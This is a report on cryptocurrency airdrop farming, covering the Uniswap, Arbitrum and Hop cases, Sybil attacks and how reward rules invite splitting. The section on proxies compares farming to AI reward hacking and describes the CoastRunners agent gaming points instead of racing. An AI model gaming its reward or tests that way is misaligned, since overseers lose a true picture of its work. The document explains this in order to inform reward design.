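# Token reward farming and its lessons for designing rewards for AI agents

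## What token reward programs are and how they get farmed

Token reward farming means doing whatever a cryptocurrency project rewards only to collect the reward. A project wants users but can observe only accounts and transactions, so it rewards those, and some people produce them in bulk. The practice grew into a small industry after 2020, and because blockchains are public, it left a record that outsiders can count. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They must also write a rule that stands in for what they want, and a system can score well on that rule without doing what they want.

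### Tokens, wallets and airdrops

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together and that anyone can read. A token is a tradable unit on such a ledger, and the project that creates a token decides who gets it first. People hold tokens in accounts called wallets. Most of the problems with token rewards arise because anyone can open any number of wallets without giving a name.

An airdrop distributes free or nearly free tokens to wallets that satisfy an eligibility rule. The rule is usually based on a wallet's activity up to a cut-off date, called the snapshot.

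Projects have several reasons to give away tokens they could sell. The SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, lists drawing interest to a new system, rewarding early users and spreading control over an open-source project, among others. Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) found two main rationales, marketing and decentralisation. Decentralisation means that ownership and control pass from the founders to a wider group, often because each token carries a vote on changes to the project. These aims can conflict. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, a study of nine large distributions, point out that giving the most to the heaviest users may stimulate activity but also concentrates votes among a few holders. They also treat attracting users for a few weeks and keeping them as separate goals. Keeping them has proved much harder.

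### Uniswap, September 2020

Uniswap is an exchange that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. People trade against pools of tokens that other users, the liquidity providers, have deposited. By September 2020, Uniswap had handled more than $20 billion in trades without a token of its own. Then a rival, SushiSwap, began drawing its users away. According to a 2024 report by the research firm Delphi Digital, this led Uniswap to launch a token, reluctantly.

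In *Introducing UNI*, Uniswap Labs announced on 16 September 2020 that past users could immediately claim 15 percent of one billion UNI tokens. About 49 million went to liquidity providers, under a formula based on how much each had supplied, second by second, since the exchange opened. Another 100 million or so went in equal shares of 400 UNI to the 251,534 addresses that had called the exchange's programs before 1 September. Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish (2024), in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, put the value of each share at the time at roughly $1,200, which makes the equal shares worth about $300 million together.

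The formula for liquidity providers measured contribution as money multiplied by time. The flat one depended only on whether a wallet had ever tried to use Uniswap, so a person who had traded once got as much as a daily trader, and someone who had used three wallets got three shares. About 12,000 of the addresses had only failed transactions. Uniswap Labs knew this and paid them anyway, at a cost of some $14 million at the launch price. The loose rule did little harm because the snapshot was taken two weeks before the announcement, so nobody who read the rule could still act on it.

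The benefit to the exchange is less clear. Halaburda and colleagues cite an analyst's finding that roughly half of the recipients stopped using Uniswap within a month. Messias and colleagues traced the tokens and found that 44 percent of them went to an exchange in the recipient's first transfer. Among recipients who sent tokens to an exchange at some point, the median wait was under three hours. Such quick selling shows that the gift did not make these recipients loyal, but it doesn't prove that they were farming. They had qualified before any rule existed, and a genuine user may sell a windfall too.

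### The expectation of the next one

A user asked "Will be there any new airdrop in future?" in *Requirements & How to claim your 400 UNI*, a thread on Uniswap's forum that explained how to claim the tokens. Two years later, an analysis on Dune, a site for blockchain data, said that UNI had "served as a model for the future" but that the airdrop had not lived up to its promise. According to Delphi Digital, users came to expect an airdrop from every new project, and projects sustained this expectation because it brought in money and attention. The fifty biggest airdrops had by then distributed more than $26.6 billion.

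That expectation undid the protection Uniswap had gotten from its retroactive snapshot, which works only if nobody guesses that it is coming. In The Block's *'We made close to $1 million'* (2023), Aram Barzani, who runs a website on airdrop strategies, said he based his strategies mostly on earlier airdrops, since projects tend to reward similar actions. His site covered around 170 projects, but he expected only 10 to 15 percent of projects ever to pay. Farmers have to pay fees, so they lose money when they guess wrong. Farming can also pay very well. LEOresearch, a pseudonymous Russian farmer, put the team's total takings at close to $1 million, about $300,000 of it from one airdrop.

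Many projects then formalized this expectation with a points program, a running score of activity that users expect the project to convert into tokens later. Blast, a network built on top of Ethereum, drew $1.1 billion in deposits this way before it launched. Unlike Uniswap's users, farmers in a points program can see their score while there is still time to raise it. Parcl, a platform for betting on property prices, gave points for deposits, trades and referrals, and nearly 160,000 wallets took part. Delphi Digital found that after the airdrop, deposits fell by 74 percent and the number of wallets active each day fell from over 10,000 to about 500. Delphi Digital acknowledges that traders' attention was also moving to more volatile tokens in those months, which may explain part of the fall.

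Under the SEC's interpretation of US securities law, tokens that reward activity from before an airdrop was announced do not count as payment for that activity, as long as the project sets no further conditions. This holds even if the project had already talked in general about a possible airdrop without giving any terms, and such talk is often enough to prompt people to start farming.

### One person, many wallets

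When a program pays per wallet, the simplest way to earn more is to have more wallets. In a Sybil attack, one person or group poses as many participants by running many accounts. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Giving the same job to several machines protects such a network, but not if one machine is posing as all of them.

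Douceur distinguishes an entity, a participant that really exists, from an identity, the name under which it appears. Other participants see only identities, and they have three possible ways to tell whether two identities belong to two entities. They can rely on a trusted authority to vouch for it, run a test themselves, or rely on other identities they have already accepted. He argues that without the authority, the other two methods fail under realistic conditions.

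Two strangers can prove that they are two people only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If an old laptop can solve a puzzle in time, someone with the computing power of fifty such laptops can pass as fifty people. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can pass it under one name, then use the same machine to pass it again under any number of others.

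Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out false identities either. Suppose a system accepts a newcomer once *q* accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker with the resources to get *q* false identities accepted can then use them to vouch for any number of others. If the honest members check identities at different times, even a weak attacker can present a different false identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 members and three vouchers required, the attacker could get 333 false identities accepted. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks remain possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about equal resources and coordination.

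Douceur's result concerns guarantees, so a project may still catch many false accounts in practice by looking for wallets that behave alike or share a source of funds. But token programs fall far outside his exceptions, since their users differ enormously in wealth and qualify one at a time over months. An authority that verifies identities solves the problem only if it checks them well. Messias and colleagues note that many projects rely on the same few services to confirm that a user is human, so a farmer who gets past one of them can profit from several airdrops. Ordinary companies have the problem too. Halaburda and colleagues cite a person who earned $194,800 from DoorDash's referral bonuses with 487 accounts. They also cite PayPal's disclosure that it believed people had opened 4.5 million accounts illegitimately in connection with its incentive campaigns.

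The number of claims farmers make depends on the form of the reward, as Halaburda and colleagues show in a simple model. Suppose each eligible claim costs a farmer *c* to produce and earns a fixed reward *r*. If *r* is below *c*, no farmer enters. If *r* is above *c*, every additional claim is profitable, and the number of claims has no limit. If the reward is instead a shared pool Ω, divided equally among all successful claims, each of *A* claims receives Ω/*A*. Every new claim shrinks the others, and farmers keep entering until Ω/*A* falls to *c*, which happens at *A* = Ω/*c* claims. For example, a pool of $1 million and a cost of $20 per claim give 50,000 claims.

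The pool limits the total payout but does not determine who receives it. In the basic version of the model, farmers produce claims more cheaply than ordinary users and take the whole pool. If an ordinary user's first claim costs less than a farmer's, a small pool goes to ordinary users, and only a larger one attracts farmers. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) adds a limit on how many accounts are worth having. When auditors treat linked accounts as one cluster, each extra account increases the farmer's exposure to a penalty, so past some number another account is not worthwhile.

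### Rules that stand in for wishes

Three terms make the comparison with AI easier. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer cares about. Uniswap wanted to share ownership with the people who had built up the exchange, but it could not measure that, so it checked whether a wallet had called certain programs. The reward specification is the full rule that turns observed behaviour into reward. Uniswap's rule gave 400 UNI to each wallet that had called those programs by the snapshot on 1 September. A strategic optimizer is an agent that models the reward rule and chooses its behaviour to score well on it. Barzani's readers fit that description, but Uniswap's users in 2019 did not, because they had no rule to model.

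A proxy can be accurate until somebody starts to aim at it. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and Messias and colleagues quote the familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of transactions a wallet makes is a fair sign of interest in a service while transactions bring nothing but the service itself. Once a project pays by the transaction and fees are low, the same number mostly reflects how many people want the payment. (Goodhart's law has several variants, which matter more for AI than they do here.)

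The corresponding failure in AI is reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In 2016, OpenAI researchers reported a well-known case in a system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a system that scored well would also race well. Instead, the system learned to circle a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. On average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players, although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

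The boat system had no concept of a rule and found the lagoon by trial and error, whereas a farmer reads the terms, or guesses them from earlier airdrops, and plans. A capable AI agent can do both, because training shapes it by reward and it can also read the test that will score it. Like a farmer, it faces a written rule that stands in for what the designers want. The comparison with farmers therefore becomes more apt as agents improve, although an AI agent doesn't need money to live on, and its designers control far more of its surroundings than a crypto project controls of a farmer's.

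### Farming and deception

Some farmers simply do a great deal of what a project seems likely to reward. Barzani used a handful of wallets to make more than 1,000 transactions on the Arbitrum network, spent about $1,000 on fees and received tokens worth $15,000. Other farmers also give a false picture of how many people are taking part. Another of The Block's interviewees, the pseudonymous Auri, used 100 wallets on the same network and made sure that nobody could easily connect them. Messias and colleagues compare farming to credit card churning, in which people take out a card for the welcome bonus and cancel it afterwards. Churning belongs with the first kind of farming, because people do it under their own names.

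People disagree about whether this is wrong. One defence is that farmers usually break no agreement, since the project has promised nothing and published no terms. Barzani, who does not regard himself as a farmer, thinks farming with many wallets is "somehow not fair", because it takes a reward the project meant to spread among real users. Auri called it "a form of a lie" but kept doing it, reasoning that big projects do not try very hard to stop it and "if that's the game that we play then just play the game."

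Halaburda and colleagues instead ask whether the activity benefits other people. Farmers who deposit money in an exchange's pools make trading cheaper for everyone while the money is there, whatever their motive. In the paper's model, excluding these farmers can leave ordinary users worse off. Sending the same token back and forth, however, contributes nothing. The argument covers only rewards for work that is useful in itself, so it doesn't help when a project needs to know how many people it has, such as when it hands out votes.

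The two kinds of conduct need different fixes. If someone with a single account can collect large rewards for worthless activity, the rule itself is bad, and checking identities will not solve the problem. If the rule works when each person has one account and fails only when someone has many, the designer has to find out who controls the accounts or stop paying per account.

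## Arbitrum: rewards per wallet and the gain from splitting

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum that handles transactions more cheaply. In March 2023 its new foundation gave past users 1.162 billion ARB tokens, 11.62 percent of the initial supply. Halaburda and colleagues valued these tokens at roughly $1.6 billion, using a launch-day price of about $1.38 each. Each ARB carries a vote on how the network is run, so it mattered who got them. Uniswap's only test had been whether a wallet had ever called its programs. Arbitrum's designers looked at how long, how often and with how much money each wallet had used the network, and they searched for farmers before paying, but they still paid per wallet.

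### Points, tiers and a cap

Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications* set the snapshot at 6 February 2023 and opened claims on 23 March. A wallet could earn one point for each of 14 actions on Arbitrum One, the main network:

- One point for bridging funds, which means moving them onto the network from elsewhere.
- Up to three for making transactions in two, six and nine different months.
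- Up to four for making more than 4, 10, 25 and 100 transactions, or dealing with that many different programs.
- Up to three for transactions worth more than $10,000, $50,000 and $250,000 in total.
- Up to three for bridging more than those same sums.

Activity on a smaller sister network, Arbitrum Nova, could add slightly to a wallet's points. A wallet with fewer than three points got nothing. Three points brought 1,250 ARB, six brought 3,250, nine brought 6,250, and twelve or more brought the maximum of 10,250. Points earned after a software upgrade on 31 August 2022 counted half, which favoured early users and made 625 ARB the smallest award.

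Nansen's *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* describes how the blockchain data company and the foundation studied wallet activity and set these thresholds above typical behavior. The median wallet had been active in one month, so the first point for persistence required two. In The Block's *Behind Arbitrum's airdrop strategy to reward real users, exclude cheats* (2023), Aurelie Barthere, the Nansen analyst who worked on the distribution, explained that the low thresholds made sure ordinary users got something, while the higher ones gave more to heavy users. She also said that the team first took a snapshot in late August 2022 but moved the date because so many genuine users arrived afterwards. The later date included those users, but it also gave farmers five more months to earn rewards, at half the rate.

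Three rules dealt with suspicious wallets directly. A wallet lost a point if all its transactions fell within 48 hours. Barthere had been shocked that more than a million wallets on Arbitrum fit this pattern. A wallet lost another point if it held less than 0.005 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, and had used no more than one program. A wallet got nothing if an earlier hunt for farmers at Hop Protocol had identified it as a Sybil.

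Offchain Labs, which created Arbitrum, also searched Nansen's data for groups of wallets under common control and removed about 135,000 wallets. Of the 2.3 million wallets that had bridged funds to Arbitrum One, 625,143 qualified in the end.

### When splitting pays

Let *f*(*x*) be the reward for a wallet with activity *x*, and let *k* be the cost of setting up and running a new wallet. Someone with activity *X* can keep it all in the wallet they already have and receive *f*(*X*). Or they can divide it evenly among *n* new wallets, which leaves them with *n*·*f*(*X*/*n*) − *nk*. Splitting pays when

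*n*·*f*(*X*/*n*) − *nk* > *f*(*X*).

Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on the shape of *f*. If a wallet with no activity earns nothing, so that *f*(0) = 0, and *f* is concave, each further unit of activity earns less than the one before. A wallet with one *n*th of the activity then earns more than one *n*th of the reward, so *n*·*f*(*X*/*n*) is larger than *f*(*X*). The difference is the gain from splitting, and splitting is worthwhile when this gain exceeds *nk*.

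If *f* is linear, the *n* wallets together earn exactly what one wallet would, and splitting only adds the cost of the wallets. If *f* is convex, each further unit earns more than the one before, so splitting loses part of the reward as well. But a convex rule has the opposite weakness, because two people can earn more by putting their activity into one wallet and sharing the proceeds. With 100 units of activity, and before the cost of wallets, the three cases look like this:

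| Rule | One wallet with 100 units | Four wallets with 25 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Concave: *f*(*x*) = √*x* | 10 | 20 |
| Linear: *f*(*x*) = *x* | 100 | 100 |
| Convex: *f*(*x*) = *x*² | 10,000 | 2,500 |

The cost of each wallet limits how many are worth creating. Under the square-root rule with *k* = 1, the owner does best with 25 wallets. They earn 2 each, leaving the owner 25 after costs, compared with 10 from a single wallet. If wallets cost nothing, adding another always increases the owner's total.

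A cap makes even a linear reward rule concave. Once a wallet reaches the cap, its owner earns nothing more from activity there but can earn the full rate again in a second wallet. Tiers have a similar effect when each step up requires much more activity than the last. Uniswap's flat 400 UNI per wallet was the extreme case, since *n* wallets earned *n* times as much as one.

Arbitrum gave more ARB per point to wallets with more points. A wallet with twelve points got 854 ARB per point and a wallet with three got only 417, so four small wallets would have received less than half as much as one large wallet with the same total points. But farmers divide transactions and money among wallets, not points, and a wallet got fewer and fewer points for these as it used more of them. It earned its first point for transaction count with five transactions but needed 101 for its fourth. Splitting the same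 activity across several wallets could therefore earn more points in total.

Suppose one user bridged more than $50,000, made over 100 transactions worth more than $50,000 in total, and spread them over nine months. That came to twelve points and the maximum of 10,250 ARB. A wallet could get three points by bridging a small sum and making five transactions over two months, which earned 1,250 ARB, the median award. Nine of these wallets received 11,250 ARB, more than the rule allowed any single wallet, for 45 transactions and hardly any capital. (These figures are for activity before the August upgrade. For activity after it, nine such wallets earned 5,625 ARB and the single user only 3,625, because too little time remained before the snapshot to earn the point for nine months.)

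The nine wallets would have lost their lead of 1,000 ARB only if each had cost at least 111 ARB, or about $153 at the launch-day price. Real wallets seem to have cost far less. ChainCatcher's *Arbitrum Airdrop Research* (2023), a translated analysis by the blockchain investigators X-explore and the news outlet Wu Blockchain, describes 1,001 recipient wallets that each withdrew about $4 from the FTX exchange on two days in June 2022. Together they received 1.04 million ARB, or more than $1,400 per wallet. *k* also includes the work of operating the wallets for months and any money added later, but these costs could have been many times larger than $4 without removing the gain from splitting.

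The cap applied to each wallet, not each person. According to another analyst's figures, quoted by ChainCatcher, one address collected 2.1 million ARB, about 200 times the cap, from more than 1,200 wallets.

### The only rule that resists both splitting and merging

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which rules remove both temptations at once. They studied Bitcoin miners, who compete for a fixed reward by contributing computing power. If miner *i* contributes *h*ᵢ, a rule turns the list of all contributions into an expected share *p*ᵢ for each miner, which can't be negative. The theorem sets four conditions:

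- The rule ignores the miners' names, so equal contributions earn equal shares.
- It pays out the whole reward.
- No miner can gain by dividing their power among several accounts.
- No group of miners can pool their power, share the proceeds in proportion to what each put in, and leave every member better off.

If miners care only about their expected reward, exactly one rule meets all four conditions, the proportional one:

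*p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ).

A small case shows why. If three miners contribute one unit each, each must get a third, because the rule treats them alike and pays out the whole reward. Now suppose there are two miners, one with two units and one with one. If the larger miner got more than two thirds, two of the three small miners in the first case could both gain by merging. If the larger miner got less than two thirds, they could pose as two small miners and collect a third for each. So the larger miner's share must be exactly two thirds. The full proof repeats this step for more miners and larger contributions.

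The result depends on its conditions. Paying in proportion to the square of each contribution still prevents splitting but rewards merging, and paying by the square root does the reverse. A designer who may hold back part of the reward can also use scaled-down versions of the proportional rule. If miners dislike risk, no rule that gives the whole reward to one randomly chosen miner can meet the conditions, unless it never pays anyone. Small miners under such a rule will always want to pool their computing power for a steadier income, which is how Chen and colleagues explain Bitcoin's mining pools. This problem disappears if each miner receives a guaranteed share of the reward, as recipients of an airdrop do.

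An airdrop differs from mining in other ways. Splitting computing power between two accounts leaves the total unchanged, whereas one person can keep twenty wallets active during the same month. The theorem also assumes that new accounts cost nothing. If opening an account were expensive, a designer could favour small users a little without making splitting worthwhile. A proportional rule can also reward something useless. Paying by trading volume removes the gain from extra wallets but still pays people to trade with themselves, as several exchanges with shared reward pools for traders found out.

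The main drawback of a proportional rule is that the largest participants get the most. If Arbitrum had paid in proportion to money bridged, someone who brought $250,000 would have received 250 times as much as someone who brought $1,000. Under the actual rule, the largest award was only about 16 times the smallest. Nansen describes a broad distribution of votes as the goal, and proportional payment would have given most of the votes to the richest users. When wallets are anonymous and easy to create, a project must either favour small users, which also favours large users who pretend to be many small ones, or let wealth determine the rewards.

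### How many farmers got paid

Because the rule rewarded splitting, Arbitrum depended on its filter to catch it. *Sybil detection*, the foundation's public description of the method, explains that researchers mapped transfers between wallets and looked for tightly connected groups, such as clusters of more than 20 wallets that sent funds to one another.

X-explore ran a similar search on the wallets that had passed. It grouped 624,136 recipient wallets using the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into communities whose members have more links with one another than chance would predict. According to ChainCatcher, 279,328 of them fell into more than 60,000 communities, and X-explore assumed that each community had one owner because its members often sent each other funds. It then applied stricter criteria and labelled 148,595 of these wallets as Sybils. Some belonged to large communities,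 and X-explore had already identified others with high confidence on Ethereum and related networks.

Halaburda and colleagues write that X-explore found that nearly 50 percent of recipient addresses belonged to the same person as another, and that almost 22 percent were in clusters of 20 or more. In the translated text of X-explore's analysis, those percentages are shares of the tokens, not of the addresses. Wallets that shared an owner with another made up about 45 percent of recipients and received 48 percent of the tokens. Wallets in clusters of 20 or more made up about 24 percent and received 21.8 percent, or 253 million ARB. If this second, stricter count is right, Offchain Labs caught slightly fewer than half of the Sybil wallets that would otherwise have qualified. Sharing the 253 million ARB among the other recipients would have given each about 530 ARB more.

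The wider estimate probably includes many people who were not farming. Without the wallets labelled as Sybils, its communities average only two or three members. One person's savings and trading wallets would form such a community, and so might the wallets of a couple who send each other money.

Large clusters can also be mistaken for farms. DL News reported on a cluster of hacked wallets that were due to receive ARB. One thief may control such wallets, but many separate victims could have carried out the activity that qualified them. The same report described a second cluster that showed the usual signs of a farm. Its 1,000 wallets were due to receive 428,750 ARB.

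The counts can also miss wallets that belong to the same farmer. When a farmer funds wallets from an exchange, the blockchain shows only that the exchange sent money to each one, as it did to thousands of strangers' wallets. X-explore picked out the 1,001 wallets funded from FTX because they had received almost identical amounts at about the same time and then called the same programs in much the same way. It could not have found the group this way if the wallets had behaved less alike. Nobody has a list of the true owners to check any of these counts against, and Nansen concedes that a farmer's wallet and a genuine user's can show exactly the same pattern.

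X-explore also inferred why Offchain Labs had missed so many. Its filter seems to have been lenient towards groups of fewer than 20 wallets, and it used no data from after the snapshot or from rival networks. One group of 198 wallets pooled its funds only after the snapshot and received 174,375 ARB.

Some of that leniency may have been deliberate. The exchange service ParaSwap had excluded 98.5 percent of its active users from an airdrop in November 2021. DL News' *‘Sybil attackers’ raid airdrops for millions with bogus wallet addresses and cunning* reports that this kept out almost all the Sybils, but also many real users, who complained loudly. A pseudonymous farmer told DL News that Arbitrum did not want to risk the same thing. The farmer was guessing at the foundation's motives, but the guess fits Barthere's concern that every organic user should get something.

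### Selling is weak evidence of farming

Another way to look for farmers is to see what recipients did with their tokens. In the 2025 version of their study of nine airdrops, Messias, Yaish and Livshits used public blockchain records to trace each airdrop's tokens to the recipients and onwards. They counted tokens as sold if the recipient's first transfer sent them to an exchange. By this measure, recipients sold between 13.56 and 65.75 percent of the tokens in each airdrop, and 28.64 percent in Arbitrum's.

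Organic users sell too, so this figure does not measure the farmers' share. Uniswap's recipients had no rule to farm, and its figure was 44 percent. Arbitrum's was lower, although it attracted far more farming.

Even after ParaSwap's severe filter, 41 percent of recipients sold their tokens at once and 61 percent stopped using the service, according to research by Fan, Min, Wu and Cai that Halaburda and colleagues cite. If quick selling came mostly from farmers, there should have been little of it after the filter. The comparison with Arbitrum is rough, since the ParaSwap figure counts recipients and the Arbitrum figure counts tokens. It still suggests that people who are given money often spend it, whether or not they farmed for it.

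The share of tokens sold early, 28.64 percent, isn't enough to determine how much of the selling farmers did. Suppose the farmers were X-explore's stricter group, which received 21.8 percent of the tokens. If they sold everything at the first opportunity, they made about three quarters of the early sales, and everyone else sold only about 9 percent of their holdings. If farmers and other users sold at the same rate, farmers made about a fifth of the early sales. Choosing between these cases would require comparing how quickly linked and unlinked wallets sold.

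The measure can also miss farmers. The address that gathered 2.1 million ARB received them from wallets with a single owner. When a farmer gathers tokens this way before selling, the first transfer goes to another wallet, so the tokens don't count as sold even if they reach an exchange an hour later.

### What happened to the network

Many airdrops bring a spike in activity and then a slump, but Arbitrum kept much of its growth. Messias and colleagues found a lasting rise in deposits after the airdrop. Nansen's *Arbitrum after the airdrop* (2023) reported that, two months on, daily users, transactions and spending on fees were all still above their earlier levels, and new wallets were appearing at a higher rate.

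The recipients seem to have contributed little to this growth. Nansen found that recipients who had kept their ARB made between 5 and 20 percent of transactions before the airdrop and about 5 percent afterwards. The lower share doesn't prove that they left, because their share would have halved if total traffic had doubled while they carried on as before. But newcomers and other users made most of the later transactions, so the network's growth is not evidence that the airdrop made recipients loyal.

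These figures also don't show that the airdrop caused the growth. Activity had been rising sharply since the summer of 2022, presumably in part because people hoped for a token, and there is no version of Arbitrum without an airdrop to compare. Halaburda and colleagues argue that quick selling and departures don't even show whether an airdrop helped or hurt its platform. The share of tokens that went to farmers doesn't show this either, since some farming is useful to others. Some of the farming on Arbitrum plainly wasn't useful. Barthere told The Block about groups of wallets, sometimes hundreds with the same source of funds, that made three to five transactions each, often by selling the same digital collectibles to themselves.

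Barthere's test of success was whether enough tokens had reached the right people for decentralised government to take over. Nansen reported that by May 2023 about 200,000 wallets had given their votes to some 16,000 delegates, and that the five largest delegates controlled nearly half the votes needed for a quorum. Holders had chosen those delegates, so farmers didn't cause this concentration. It arose despite the foundation's cap on what any one wallet could receive.

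## Hop Protocol: what a farm earns and the traces it leaves

Hop Protocol is a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. In May 2022, ten months before Arbitrum's airdrop, it announced a token called HOP and an award for past users. The searches on Arbitrum estimated how many tokens went to linked wallets, but not what farmers had spent to get them. Outsiders can estimate both for Hop because its team published the transactions it had examined and offered to pay people who reported farmers. This gave researchers a list of suspected farms, and they could add up each one's fees.

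### The farmer's sum

The Block's *Ethereum bridge Hop Protocol unveils token and airdrop for early users* put the bridge's transfers since 2021 at more than $2 billion. Hop set aside 33.5 million HOP, 3.35 percent of the supply, for the people who had made them. To qualify, a wallet needed at least two transfers worth $1,000 or more in total. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, give the value of a wallet's award as

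*R* = 330.4883 × *e* × *v* × $0.1321.

The first number is the base award in tokens and the last is the price of a token at launch. The multiplier *e* rewards early use, falling steadily from 2 for a wallet that first used the bridge on 17 June 2021 to 1 for a wallet that started on 1 April 2022. The multiplier *v* is 1 for a total volume of at least $1,000, 2 for at least $2,000 and 3 for $3,000 or more. Someone who started on 1 April 2022 and moved $1,000 therefore got HOP worth $43.66.

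Because *v* rises in steps, most extra volume earns nothing. A wallet gets the same award for $1,999 as for $1,000, and then one more dollar adds at least $43.66. Every transfer costs fees, so a farmer who knows the rule will stop just above a step. Beyond $3,000 there are no more steps, and the only way to earn more is to open another wallet. For wallets that started late, with *e* = 1, the awards before fees are:

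| Plan | Total volume | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Three wallets with $1,000 each | $3,000 | $131 |
| One wallet with $3,000 | $3,000 | $131 |
| One wallet with $6,000 | $6,000 | $131 |
| Two wallets with $3,000 each | $6,000 | $262 |

Splitting $3,000 three ways earns nothing extra, because each full $1,000 up to that amount earns the same reward whether or not the money is split. Above $3,000, splitting earns more because of the cap, as it did at Arbitrum.

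A farm needs much less money than these volumes suggest, because it can send the same money across the bridge repeatedly. *Hunting the hunters* (Lau, 2022), written by a developer who reported farmers to Hop, lists seven transfers in which one wallet sent about $700 back and forth between two low-fee networks. Five such transfers are enough to pass $3,000. Each one reduced the sum by about $2, so five would have cost around $10, plus gas (the fee for recording a transaction), and earned an award of at least $131. The owner could then send the remaining $690 to the next wallet and start again.

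The last two crossings would have added nothing to the award, but the farmer couldn't have known that because Hop published its rule only after the activity it rewarded. Farmers who can read the rule would be expected to crowd just above the steps, but Hop's farmers had to guess. Some guessed too high. The ten reported wallets with the highest expected awards had each moved between about $5,500 and $85,000. At the rate Lau's wallet paid, moving $85,000 would cost some $220, about two thirds of that wallet's expected award. Other farmers moved too little to qualify. Hop's co-founder Chris Whinfrey said there were "way too many Sybil attackers in the $500 to $1000 range", so the team set the minimum above them, which also excluded genuine users who had moved small sums.

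### Paying the public to report farms

*Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) reports that 43,058 wallets initially met the minimum and that Hop's team identified 10,253 of them as Sybils. The team then asked the public to find more. According to the offer quoted by Lau, Hop would propose paying reporters 25 percent of the tokens they saved, after a one-year lockup. If several people reported the same wallet, the first would get the credit.

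In his report, Lau describes tracing transfers among more than 30,000 eligible wallets, dropping the small clusters, and checking by hand those whose members kept repeating the same actions. One set of wallets had moved roughly $1,000 at a time back and forth, while another had mostly sent $200 to $300 in one direction. Lau connected the two sets only because wallets from both had exchanged funds on the networks Ethereum and Avalanche.

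shanefontaine (2023), in *[HIP-30] HOP Airdrop Sybil Hunter Distribution*, the proposal to pay the reporters, credits them with saving almost 3.5 million HOP. They received a quarter of that, 869,567 HOP, across 35 addresses, with nearly half going to four addresses. The lockup cost them money, because their share would have been worth about $115,000 at the launch price but DL News' *Snitches get riches* valued it at $78,750 a year later.

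One reporter said that the owner of 35 listed wallets had offered a bribe to delete the report. The terms of the scheme made such offers attractive. A farmer stood to lose the whole award and the reporter to gain a quarter of it, so both would come out ahead with any bribe in between. What limited this was that the reports were public and anyone else could report the same wallets. (LayerZero, which later ran a larger bounty scheme, first offered farmers an amnesty.)

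### What the reported farms would have earned

Luo and colleagues took 150 reports that Hop had accepted, covering 3,551 wallets, and treated each report as one farm. They collected the wallets' transactions on five networks and calculated the award each wallet would have received if nobody had caught it. They then subtracted gas and the bridge's charges, which they measured as the difference between the value sent and the value that arrived.

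By this estimate, 104 of the 150 farms, or 69.3 percent, would have made a profit. The other 46 would have lost money even if they had escaped detection. Most profits would have been below $10,000, although a few farms would have collected more than $40,000 in rewards. The average award per wallet was no more than $200 in most farms.

Some of the inputs are doubtful. In the paper's text, the multiplier for early use ranges from 1 to 2, but nine of the ten wallets in its table of highest awards have multipliers above 2. The highest award, $341, uses a multiplier of 2.6045. With a maximum of 2, no wallet could have earned more than $262. If the calculation overstated the multiplier for other early wallets too, fewer than 104 farms would have been profitable. The token price, however, might make the estimate too low. CoinDesk (2022) reported HOP trading at over 16 cents the day after launch,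 and at that price every award would have been worth about a fifth more.

The calculation also leaves out the farmers' time and any income from elsewhere. Farmers were hoping for several airdrops at once, and moving money onto Arbitrum could help them qualify for Arbitrum's airdrop as well as Hop's, so a farm that lost money on HOP could still have been a good investment overall.

The larger problem is that the sample contains only farms that somebody caught, so it misses farmers who kept their wallets well separated. Those farmers may have earned more, by running more wallets for longer, or less, because separating wallets takes extra fees and work. The 69.3 percent figure applies only to careless or unlucky farmers, and there is no way to extend it to the rest.

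Hop disqualified these wallets only from the award for using the bridge. They kept whatever they had earned by lending money to the bridge, because that award depended on how much they lent and for how long. As the last section's theorem would suggest, a farmer gains nothing by splitting such a deposit across twenty wallets, so Hop did not need to know who owned them.

### Three kinds of trace

To run many wallets cheaply, a farmer reuses money and repeats actions, and both leave traces on a public ledger. Luo and colleagues measured three of these traces in the Hop reports, and two of them again in 198 reported farms at LayerZero, a system for sending tokens and messages between blockchains.

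The first trace is a common funder or receiver. A new wallet needs money for gas, and a farmer usually wants the money back at the end. For each farm, the researchers found the address that had sent funds to the most wallets and the one that had received funds from the most, then calculated what share of the farm's wallets each had sent funds to or received them from. In 61 of the Hop farms, a single address had funded all the other wallets, and in 31, a single address had received funds from all the others.

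Money moving down a line of wallets leaves a trail of sequential transfers. Luo and colleagues linked a transfer into a wallet with a transfer out of it if the two occurred within 30 minutes of each other and their values differed by no more than 1 percent, then joined the links into chains. Lau's $700 produces a long chain because it keeps circulating, whereas a person who bridges $1,000 and leaves it there produces none.

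The paper measures uniformity by fitting up to three typical values to each farm's transaction counts and counting the wallets close to one of them. It does the same for volumes.

| Trace | Hop, 150 farms | LayerZero, 198 farms |
|---|---|---|
| One address funded over 80% of the farm | 83 (55%) | not measured |
| One address received from over 80% of the farm | 46 (31%) | not measured |
| Over half the wallets made sequential transfers | 74 (49%) | 161 (81%) |
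| At least 80% uniformity in transaction counts | 100 (67%), within 2 transactions | about a third within 5, nearly two thirds within 10 |
| At least 80% uniformity in volumes | about 67 (45%), within 300 tokens | volumes varied widely |

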